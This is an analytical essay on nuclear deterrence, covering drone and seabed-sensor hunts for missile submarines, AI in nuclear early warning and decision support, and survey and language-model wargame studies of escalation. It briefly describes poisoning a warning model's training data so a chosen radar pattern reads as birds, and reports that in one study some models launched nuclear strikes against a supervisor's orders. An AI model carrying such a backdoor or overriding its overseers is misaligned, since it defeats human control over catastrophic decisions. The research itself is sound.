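Suppose a Russian attack submarine loses contact with a French missile submarine west of Brittany, and the French boat moves away at 5 knots (nautical miles per hour) in an unknown direction. After 24 hours it could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles. A drone moving at 10 knots that detects anything within 5 nautical miles on either side sweeps a strip 10 nautical miles wide, or 2,400 square nautical miles a day. Covering the circle in a day would take about 19 drones, even if it stopped growing.

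The number depends heavily on the width of the strip and on how much time the drones waste on false contacts:

| Width of strip | Time lost to false contacts | Area swept per drone per day | Drones needed to cover the circle once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | none | 4,800 | about 10 |
| 10 miles | none | 2,400 | about 19 |
| 10 miles | half | 1,200 | about 38 |
| 2 miles | none | 480 | about 94 |
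| 2 miles | half | 240 | about 188 |

If better processing widened a 10-mile strip by a fifth, the attacker would need 16 drones instead of 19. If the drones were losing half their time to false contacts, a program that eliminated those contacts would cut the number needed from 38 to 19. In this example, AI helps more by ruling out false contacts, such as whales and trawlers, than by detecting submarines from slightly further away. But a quieter submarine that narrowed the strip from 10 miles to 2 would more than cancel both improvements combined.

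Covering the circle once doesn't guarantee finding the submarine, because it can move into water that the drones have already searched. For a random search, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the area swept divided by the area in which the submarine could be. Sweeping an area equal to the whole circle (c = 1) gives a 63 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance takes about three times as much searching, and a 99 per cent chance takes more than four times as much, the same multiples that Stefanick gives.

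The circle also keeps growing. By the end of the second day its radius is 240 miles and its area about 181,000 square miles. Adding up c hour by hour as the circle expands gives the 19 drones about a 40 per cent chance of finding the boat during the second day. Their overall chance stays below 64 per cent however long they search. Reaching 95 per cent by the end of the second day would take about 113 drones.

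These figures are for a submarine that is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. A real submarine would turn around at some point, which would help the drones, but it would also hear and avoid some of them. Battery-powered drones would struggle to sustain 10 knots for two days. The attacker would also have to know the submarine's starting position.

A hostile boat is most likely to find a missile submarine outside its home port, where it can start following the submarine as it leaves and avoid having to search for it. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, when the American boats were much quieter. Without that advantage, trailing is unreliable. Drones don't solve this problem, because a drone would have to match the submarine's speed quietly for weeks.

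An attacker could also place sensors on the seabed in advance. Furgolle cites an American system, TRAPS, with an estimated detection range of 20 nautical miles against a submarine cruising at 15 knots, and calculates that about 25 modules would cover an area of 200 by 200 nautical miles. That estimate is optimistic, since 25 circles with a 20-mile radius, spaced 40 miles apart, leave about a fifth of the square uncovered. A patrolling missile submarine would also be harder to detect, because it would normally move more slowly and make less noise. Even at Furgolle's spacing, covering ten million square kilometres, around a tenth of the Atlantic, would take about 1,800 modules, and the US Navy plans to buy only around 50.

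### Will the oceans become transparent?

Some analysts expect all these obstacles to be overcome. The subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University's National Security College, warns that keeping missile submarines hidden may be an "insuperable" task. In September 2025, City St George's, a university in London, published a similar argument that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. In that account, AI would coordinate the whole hunt and make it predictive, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. The head of the Canadian navy, Vice-Admiral Angus Topshee, has also warned of "effectively transparent" oceans. In response, the British defence ministry acknowledged that submarines face growing challenges, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *UK responds to Canadian submarine warning*.

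This argument is most plausible when it relies on many linked sensors rather than a single breakthrough device. Chinese researchers claim to have simulated such a network, with AI reducing the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a 2025 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the simulation assumed many layers of connected active and passive sensors, and probably detailed data on the target's sound. A navy could build such a network in a strait or in waters it controls, but Russia would have to build one across the Atlantic, near NATO's ships and aircraft.

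In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to a House of Commons committee made the same point about scale. NASA once layered several sensors to see everything in a patch of coastal water reaching about 25 miles from shore, but nobody can do that across an entire ocean. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled underwater sound and found that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied, which helps submarines stay hidden.

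Gilli and Gilli, in the book edited by Morgan and Péczeli, compare submarines with missiles in fixed silos. A silo takes years, heavy equipment and many workers to build. Machine learning can compare satellite images of the site over time and detect small changes in the landscape. Once an attacker has found a silo, its location doesn't change, whereas a submarine's position goes out of date within hours. The sea also offers many kinds of hiding place, including shallow coastal water, where sound carries poorly. So they expect hiding a submarine to remain easier than hiding a silo, but they don't make the same claim about mobile launchers on land.

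They also call hiding underwater a "massive hurdle" for countries building their first missile submarines, because the United States is so good at hunting submarines. Britain and France have decades of practice and are American allies, so the warning applies much less to them.

The sceptics are more convincing about the open Atlantic over the next 20 years, the period Stefanick considers. But he studied American, Russian and Chinese submarines. British and French submarines, like American ones, have access to the open ocean, but there are fewer of them, which makes each fleet more vulnerable. Their replacements should also still be in service after those 20 years.

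### Hunting the hunters

Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines faster than it threatens them, because a navy can install and repair sensors more easily near home than off a distant enemy's coast. An attack submarine searching for a missile submarine may run into the defender's sensors first. If the sensors are three times as likely to detect the attack submarine in any given hour as it is to find its target, they will detect it first three times out of four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer through a field of sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Defenders can also use decoys and jamming to create false contacts.

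Britain's main new project of this kind is Atlantic Bastion, a plan to watch the North Atlantic with aerial, surface and underwater drones. It is mainly meant to counter Russian submarines, but its sensors could also help protect British ones. Furgolle attributes the plan partly to the Royal Navy's shortage of conventional ships and submarines. *Atlantic Bastion* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, warns that the brief plans published so far leave a range of technical problems unsolved. Britain would face the same problems with batteries, communications and false contacts as anyone hunting British submarines.

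### If a government believed its submarines were exposed

A government could lose confidence in its submarines even if none had been lost. Furgolle suggests that navies may exploit the opacity of the sea to intimidate rivals by claiming to have a decisive new weapon. A claim to have found a submarine would be especially hard to check, because a navy with a real detection method would have good reason to hide how it worked.

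Ellison and colleagues list five ways to secure a second strike: having more weapons than an enemy can destroy, hiding them, moving them, hardening them, and loosening control over their launch. If Britain feared for its deterrent, it could try to keep a second submarine at sea, but it couldn't sustain that for long with a fleet of four. It could also keep its submarines closer to home, protected by ships and aircraft, as Russia does, but those ships and aircraft would be unavailable for other work. France could disperse its Rafales, but Moscow might read that as preparation for an attack.

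Loosening control over missile launches would be the most dangerous response. A prime minister who expected Britain's only submarine on patrol to be sunk within hours might let its commander fire in more circumstances.

Britain can at least partly test a Russian claim to have found its submarines by hunting them with its own sensors and software. If the navy can't find a boat this way even when it knows the boat's approximate position, the government has some reason to doubt that Russia has found it, though Russia may have sensors that Britain lacks.

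## What can go wrong when AI assists nuclear warning and launch decisions?

A government with hidden submarines can wait before it retaliates, but it still has to work out whether it has been attacked. Software has helped with that since the Cold War. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2025) distinguishes this older software from the models that nuclear powers are considering now, because the two fail in different ways.

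The older software is rule-based. During the Cold War it helped plan the logistics of launch orders and target and guide missiles. Early-warning systems were also partly automatic, but they passed their information to people, who judged whether an attack was under way. Rule-based software works well with predictable inputs but badly in situations its rules don't cover.

Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern image classifiers and large language models, passes data through many layers of simple calculations. It appeals to people who run warning centres because it can handle inputs that nobody wrote a rule for. But it can also produce a confident answer that nothing in its training data supports. Engineers call this a hallucination, and in a vision model it can mean detecting an object that isn't there.

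In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) found that some experts consider these models too unpredictable for any safety-critical job, while others expect better predictions and faster analysis, along with serious risks. In her 2025 brief, Saltini ties the risk to the model's flaws, its place in or near the command system, and the amount of human control and backup around it. Much also depends on the job. A model that hallucinates during a war game may even be useful, because it presents officers with situations they would not have imagined.

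### Too few attacks to learn from

No state has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so no recordings of one exist. A program can learn to recognise a launch from satellite recordings of the heat from test flights and space launches, but there have been too few nuclear crises to teach it whether a launch is the start of a war. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report, write that this shortage compels reliance on large language models. "Compels" seems too strong, since engineers can also simulate attacks. But a simulation contains its designers' assumptions, and a program trained only on salvos of hundreds of missiles may miss an attack that begins with one.

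The training data can also misrepresent how common attacks are. Suppose half of the examples are simulated attacks and half are harmless events. The program will report a 99 per cent chance of attack whenever the evidence is 99 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event. If only one event in 10,000 is really an attack, the same evidence supports a chance of about 1 per cent. To correct for this, engineers would need to know how common attacks really are, which nobody knows.

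An officer who doubts a deep-learning model's alarm often can't find out what set it off. According to Saltini, no current technique makes a large model interpretable without some loss of performance. This overstates the trade-off a little, because engineers can study a trained network without changing it. But that work is slow and gives only partial answers, so it wouldn't help an officer who has only minutes.

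Opacity also makes tampering harder to detect. An intruder who reached the training data could train a warning program to label one particular radar pattern as birds, then build missiles that produce the pattern. The intruder could also make something harmless look like a missile to the program. Su and colleagues note that experts from China and the United States have discussed cyber operations by third parties who want to provoke a conflict. Such a group would prefer to fake an attack. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) adds that an enemy might instead extract secrets from a model, such as the location of a key facility, or knock it offline so that a warning arrives late.

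### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a secret bunker near Moscow when a newly installed warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched a missile. It soon indicated four more. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that Petrov had only a hunch that the warning was wrong. His instructions were to pass it on, but he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

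According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with so few missiles. Investigators found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch. The Soviet military first praised Petrov, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to an account at the National Security Archive.

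SIPRI's 2025 analysis uses the Petrov case to argue for human judgement. Petrov could doubt the computer because he knew things it did not measure, such as how an American first strike would probably begin and how new the warning system was. SIPRI adds that AI cannot yet exercise doubt or recognise the taboo on nuclear use. A program can report low confidence, but it is much harder to build one that still checks whether its own satellite is faulty when its confidence is high.

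Oko was only partly automated and long predated deep learning, so the case is evidence about trusting machines in general. Investigators traced its false alarm to sunlight on clouds, but they might struggle to find the cause of a deep-learning model's mistake.

People under stress also make mistakes. Thirty years later, Petrov was still convinced that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack. According to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he was the only officer at the station with a civilian education, and he described the others as professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, having a person in the bunker would not have been a safeguard against a false alarm on almost any other night.

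Petrov was right to doubt the alarm, but a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. Even if only one Soviet duty officer in ten would have doubted it, there was a 10 per cent chance that such an officer would be on shift. Chatham House compares the incident with two other scares, NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 and the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The comparison helps to explain how people reach such judgements, but it can't show how often they get them right.

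It is also hard to say how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have waited for other evidence. Podvig (2025) argues in *False alarms and incidents* that any assessment of such an event has to consider the doctrine and command procedures around it.

An American false alarm shows the limits of Petrov's reasoning. Computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, once showed 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned that software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live system. An officer who asked whether this looked like a real first strike would have had to say yes, because the simulation was designed to look like one.

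### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a satellite network checks for an attack a million times, and an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks, or 100 in all. The network detects 99 per cent of attacks, so it raises 99 correct alarms. It also raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 checks, or about 1,000 times. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so any one alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. An officer who had heard only that the network detects 99 per cent of attacks would probably guess far higher.

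A ground radar with the same error rates could check the satellites' alarms. If its errors are unrelated to the satellites', it will confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only one of the 1,000 false alarms, so when both systems raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to 99 per cent. But the radar data may run through a program trained on the same faulty examples as the satellite program. If that program repeats all the satellites' errors, the chance stays at about 9 per cent.

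Partial overlap does a surprising amount of damage:

| Share of the satellites' false alarms that the radar repeats through a common fault | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| All | 9% |

A government could slide down this table without noticing, for instance by buying the software for both sensors from one supplier.

The chance of an attack before any alarm sounds matters just as much. In a severe crisis, it might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single satellite alarm would then be 91 per cent likely to be real, even though the satellites are no more reliable than before.

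The same calculation can include Petrov's reasoning. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. The chance of a real attack then falls from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But this reasoning works only against an enemy who would strike on a large scale. France keeps the option of a single nuclear warning strike, so a Russian officer who dismissed a lone French missile as a false alarm could be wrong.

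The argument for human judgement requires only that people make different mistakes from machines, even if they are no more accurate. An officer who telephones a radar station has a separate source of information, but one who looks only at the computer's display does not. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a blog post, makes the related point that the problem is "a bit more complex" than keeping a human in the loop.

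### When the officer stops checking

Automation bias makes a person a poor second check on an alarm. If the officer in the example approves nine out of ten false alarms and nearly all real ones, approval raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9 per cent to only about 10 per cent.

SIPRI points out that this can happen even to people who fully understand how a system works, because they lack time to check it or the data are too complex. Users may also overestimate what a language model can do, because it answers questions easily on almost any subject.

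Reliability makes the problem worse. Petrov had good reason to distrust Oko because it was new, but he would have had much less if it had worked perfectly for ten years. Improving a warning program may therefore weaken the human check on it, and operators may be out of practice when it makes a rare mistake. SIPRI suggests training operators to challenge AI recommendations and giving them several sources to compare. Both would help, although operators cannot practise on a real nuclear attack.

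People can also trust a program too little, as Saltini notes. After a month of false alarms, officers may ignore a real one. That mistake would be terrible, but it would not disarm a country that could still retaliate from a submarine.

### What the president sees

SIPRI divides decision-support systems into those that organise information (descriptive), those that estimate what will happen (predictive) and those that recommend actions (prescriptive). It warns that even a descriptive system can push a leader towards escalation through its layout or wording.

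Suppose that in the Baltic crisis described earlier, French intelligence intercepts 4,000 messages overnight and a language model summarises them in a page. The summary includes an order to move warheads out of storage but omits a later message showing that the order was part of an exercise. It contains no false statements and no recommendations, yet after reading it the president thinks an attack is much more likely. Such a summary could do as much harm as a faulty sensor. In the false-alarm example, raising the chance of an attack estimated before the alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raised the chance that a satellite alarm was real from 9 per cent to 91 per cent.

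Aides have always left things out when filtering information for leaders, but a president can ask an aide what is missing. Ten aides with different backgrounds will also probably miss different things, though they may all miss the same message if they use the same AI model.

AI predictions can also mislead leaders. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions. A computer can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it has no such laws for calculating whether Moscow is bluffing. If a screen shows both results as percentages, a tired president may trust them equally. The French president decides alone, so no one with equal authority could catch the mistake.

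### Who is short of time?

Faster software can shorten deliberation in two ways. It speeds up the fighting, which leaves less time to respond, and it delivers options sooner, so staff may expect a faster decision. Petrov benefited from procedures that, according to his account in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, did not limit how long officers could think before they reported a strike. A modern system that automatically forwarded every unanswered alarm after two minutes would impose such a limit.

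The pressure is greatest on states that keep missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. SIPRI puts Russia and the United States in this group and says that France has neither the policy nor the capability. Britain can also wait, as long as its government believes its patrolling submarine is hidden. Europeans therefore have at least as much to fear from Russian software as from their own. A false alarm in Russia could lead to a missile attack on Europe, however careful France and Britain had been.

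### What AI could improve

Better software could reduce false alarms. In the example, cutting the satellites' false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would reduce the number of false alarms from 1,000 to about 100 and raise the chance that any one alarm was real from 9 to 50 per cent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change that chance. This is encouraging because the training data lacks mainly attacks, while satellites record harmless events, such as sunlight on clouds, every day, and a program can learn from them.

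AI in warning and surveillance systems might also give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that this could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and staff need six to check the warning, a program that cut the checks to two minutes would leave the president 13 minutes instead of nine. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, thinks military AI is instead moving towards faster systems with less time between alert and action. Outsiders can't tell which is happening inside nuclear command. Either is possible, depending on whether governments use the saved minutes for thinking.

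Communications and cyber defence look like safer places to start using AI. Programs that reroute orders or look for intruders will also make mistakes. A defensive program might cut a healthy link because its traffic looked odd, but a network with several links would keep working.

Saltini's standard is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences, and she expects AI to be most useful where the task is narrow and the system has backups. Routing software meets this standard if other communication links work without it. A classifier that alone decides which satellite signals reach the duty officer does not meet it, even if it is more accurate than the officer, because nobody would see what it had discarded.

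### No AI in the nuclear system, but still a nuclear risk

Even if France, Britain, Russia and the United States all kept AI out of nuclear command, AI elsewhere in their armed forces could still endanger it, according to SIPRI's 2025 analysis. This is because conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, bases, launchers and command links, an overlap specialists call entanglement. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

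In the Baltic crisis, NATO's targeting software might give a Russian radar high priority because it guides air-defence missiles. If the radar also helps to warn Moscow of nuclear attack, destroying it would leave Russia less able to detect one. NATO would be trying to protect its aircraft, but Russian commanders would have to ask whether a nuclear strike was about to follow. SIPRI gives a similar example in which an AI-assisted cyberattack hits a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim treats it as an attack on its deterrent. In both cases, AI makes the attack easier or quicker to carry out and leaves people less time to ask what else the target does.

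According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine's AI-guided drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to a warning system does not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up such a raid with. Moscow might interpret the same damage very differently if American, British or French forces had caused it.

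Su and colleagues also describe the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles and one struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Citing a Pakistani research centre, Su and colleagues add that the missiles had AI-based guidance. Even if they did, the danger came from the missile's speed and the location of the base, so the episode is much better evidence for entanglement than for any danger from AI.

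SIPRI leaves open whether AI creates new nuclear risks or worsens existing ones. These cases suggest that it worsens existing risks, since armies could hit dual-use radars long before they had machine learning. AI could make such strikes more common by helping an army find and attack more targets in a day. NATO could reduce the danger by listing Russian sites that have a nuclear role and requiring an officer to review any that its software selects as targets. The list would be incomplete, however, because Russia keeps some of those roles secret.

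## What have experiments shown about AI in nuclear crises?

Researchers can't create a real nuclear crisis to study AI's effects, so they use surveys and simulations. In the surveys, people read about an invented crisis and say how they would respond. Their answers can suggest whether an automated threat makes people more willing to back down. In the simulations, language models play out an invented crisis, and researchers record the choices and advice the models produce.

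### A threat that runs itself

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament (MPs) and members of the public to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

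In one version of the threat, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

The automated threat works like a trick in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car should win, because only the other driver can still swerve. Putin's ordinary threat is weak because NATO could send its aircraft anyway and bet that he would not start a nuclear war that might destroy Russia. If a computer will fire regardless of what he wants, NATO loses that bet. But a leader never gives up control completely,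 since people have to build the system and turn it on, and they may keep a way to override it.

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 MPs in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two threats, while the MPs read both in random order. For the last two surveys, the researchers made the test harder by removing a sentence saying a computer would make the final decision.

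The table gives the difference that automation made, in percentage points. "Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the difference.

| Question | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Should Britain help NATO cross the line? | Less support | Less support, not significant | About 9 points less support |
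| How likely is Russia to launch by mistake? | Just over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first public survey, the result was 12.3 for deliberate nuclear use and 13 for an accident. In the same survey, 20 per cent of people who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the other threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it.

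Nine percentage points represents only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points. The public's figure of 12.3 points is more certain, with a lower limit of at least 5 points.

The MPs' result also depends on how their answers are counted. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the drop of 9 percentage points appears only when the researchers reduce that scale to support or no support. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also reports how MPs reacted to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Replacing that warning with an explicit nuclear threat cut support for crossing the line by about 4 percentage points, and automating the threat cut it by another 9. On the full scale, the explicit threat had the larger effect, lowering support by 0.39 of a point, compared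 with 0.18 for automation. The survey therefore can't settle whether automating a nuclear threat matters more to MPs than making the threat explicit.

The steering-wheel theory predicts that people back down from an automated threat because they find it more believable. The MPs backed down even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both guesses are plausible, but the survey didn't test either of them.

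The MPs also risked nothing by answering. In a real crisis, fear might make them more willing to back down. But Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, and MPs might be reluctant to abandon British troops. MPs would not make the decision themselves, though a prime minister would want their support.

### Perimeter and the American proposals

Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because the Soviet Union had already automated part of its nuclear retaliation with the Perimeter system described earlier. (They also call it Dead Hand, a name that Gilli and Gilli reserve for the fully automatic version that Moscow rejected.) Once someone activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to the officers in the bunker,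 on the assumption that the leaders were dead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), those officers were to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles.

Perimeter is a weak precedent for the machine in the survey. It would have acted only after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and people would still have fired the rockets. The machine in the survey would fire first, at countries defending an ally, with no human involved. Perimeter also could not have helped Moscow seize Estonia, because it did nothing while the leadership was alive and reachable.

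The best-known American proposal is closer to Perimeter. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to order retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that they have since repeated the call. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College attacked the idea, largely because it could lead to an accidental launch.

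Nichols has the better argument, at least for countries with missile submarines at sea. Since hidden submarines can retaliate later, a machine that retaliates within minutes adds little benefit and creates a risk of retaliating by mistake. The proposal makes more sense if an attack could cut off every order to the submarines, but adding communication links would be a safer remedy.

### Claiming to have the machine

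A leader might want the bargaining power of an automated system without the risk that it mistakes a training flight for an attack. The leader could announce the system without turning it on, or even building it. Other governments would struggle to disprove the claim, because they can't inspect software by satellite.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader's false claim to have the system needs to be only somewhat believable. Suppose NATO thinks the system is equally likely to be real or a bluff. If belief in the threat rises in proportion to that likelihood, the 12.3-point increase from the first public survey becomes about 6 points, which the bluffing leader gains without giving up any control. The leader could make the claim more convincing by staging a test or warning governments privately, or could stay deliberately vague.

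Bluffing that a response is automatic has its own risks. If NATO sends one aircraft over the line and nothing happens, a leader who made an ordinary threat can say he chose restraint, but one who said the response was automatic has either been caught lying or shown that the machine doesn't work. A state that has publicly promised human control would also have to break that promise to claim its response was automatic. And if the stakes are low, NATO may doubt that anyone would take such a risk.

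The surveys can't show how well a bluff would work, because the researchers told all participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. One agency might tell a real prime minister that the system was probably on, while another might say it probably didn't exist.

### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

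One of the invented states has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. On each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the opponent's move. Each then announces an intention and privately chooses an action, and the action need not match the announcement. They choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both actions take effect at the same time, and nuclear moves carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that makes them more extreme.

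Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. That may be slightly too high, because he counts every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards on his escalation ladder, and two of those higher moves are only threats against cities. He reports three cases in which models made such threats before any nuclear use. If those were separate games in which no strike followed, the true figure would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent.

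All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which models chose 45 times.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included alerts and weapons tests as well as strikes, and after 18 per cent of moves at or above the level of a limited strike. Most of these moves were closer to compellence, which means forcing an opponent to change course, though Payne treats the results as a failure of deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz note that scholars generally consider compellence harder than deterrence. Each game began with a crisis already under way and one side assigned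 the role of aggressor, so the games could not show whether a threat would have prevented the crisis.

The models wrote about deterrence in the vocabulary of Cold War strategists. When Claude was losing ground, it wrote that "conventional deterrence has failed" because its opponent would accept more risk. GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear signalling would show resolve "without triggering immediate response", but Claude escalated immediately. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". This vocabulary is unsurprising, because the models were trained on a great deal of strategic writing, and it doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the move. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but did little about it.

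Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war, citing a game in which two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, reached nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With one game supporting the claim and one against it, credibility explains very little here. What opponents expected a model to do seems to matter more. GPT-5.2's opponents believed that it would hold back, and took advantage.

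### Did the rules invite escalation?

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. If one side launches a major conventional assault and the other uses a tactical nuclear weapon, the side that used the nuclear weapon gains ground. If a model makes a concession while its opponent attacks, it loses ground faster than if it had done nothing, and its military losses are only slightly lower. The score doesn't account for voters, allies or civilian deaths. The models saw verbal descriptions instead of the numbers behind them, but they also saw the results of every previous turn and could work out which actions gained territory.

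Some of the prompts encourage nuclear use more strongly than the rules do. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, the prompt states that hesitation means annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in that scenario. Another prompt tells the model that its regime faces destruction and that it must consider all options. A model doing what its briefing recommended is poor evidence that the nuclear taboo is weak.

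Payne's best reply is that the models behaved differently under the same rules. Claude reached high levels of escalation with or without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 played at least one whole game without using a nuclear weapon. This is a fair defence of his comparison between models, but a weaker defence of the overall escalation rate, because the rules allowed restraint but penalised it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models.

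With deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and escalated much further. Payne takes this as a warning that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The warning is sensible, but if deadlines made no difference, a gap in win rates at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and higher stakes, so, as Payne acknowledges, he can't fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the deadlines.

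Other simulations have produced broadly similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier wargame study by Rivera and colleagues, in which every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear choices were rare. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

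RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers a calmer reading. It finds that nuclear weapons tend to be used in AI simulations when one side is about to lose a regional war, and that their use usually stays limited. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. This mostly agrees with Payne, whose models also used tactical weapons far more readily than they started all-out nuclear war. They disagree about how reassuring this is. Even a limited nuclear war would be devastating for Estonia or Poland if it were fought there.

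### Playing the leader and advising one

A language model is more likely to draft options for an officer than to make a president's decisions, which no European government proposes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that advisory use. Researchers at CSIS and the American company Scale AI gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios and asked what a state should do, without a score to win. The 76 escalation scenarios offered choices from no escalation to nuclear use and put each of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Britain and France, in the decision-maker's role.

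The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

That looks far safer than Payne's result, partly because the two studies count differently. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players combined. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike per game would be 1 − 0.981^31, or about 45 per cent. Payne's players were still more aggressive per choice. At least 268 of their roughly 650 choices, or 41 per cent, were at the nuclear level, though his category includes steps milder than a strike.

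Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once and gets a firm recommendation can't tell whether the model would give the same one a minute later. This inconsistency also weakens Payne's results, since he ran so few games that a second tournament might have different winners.

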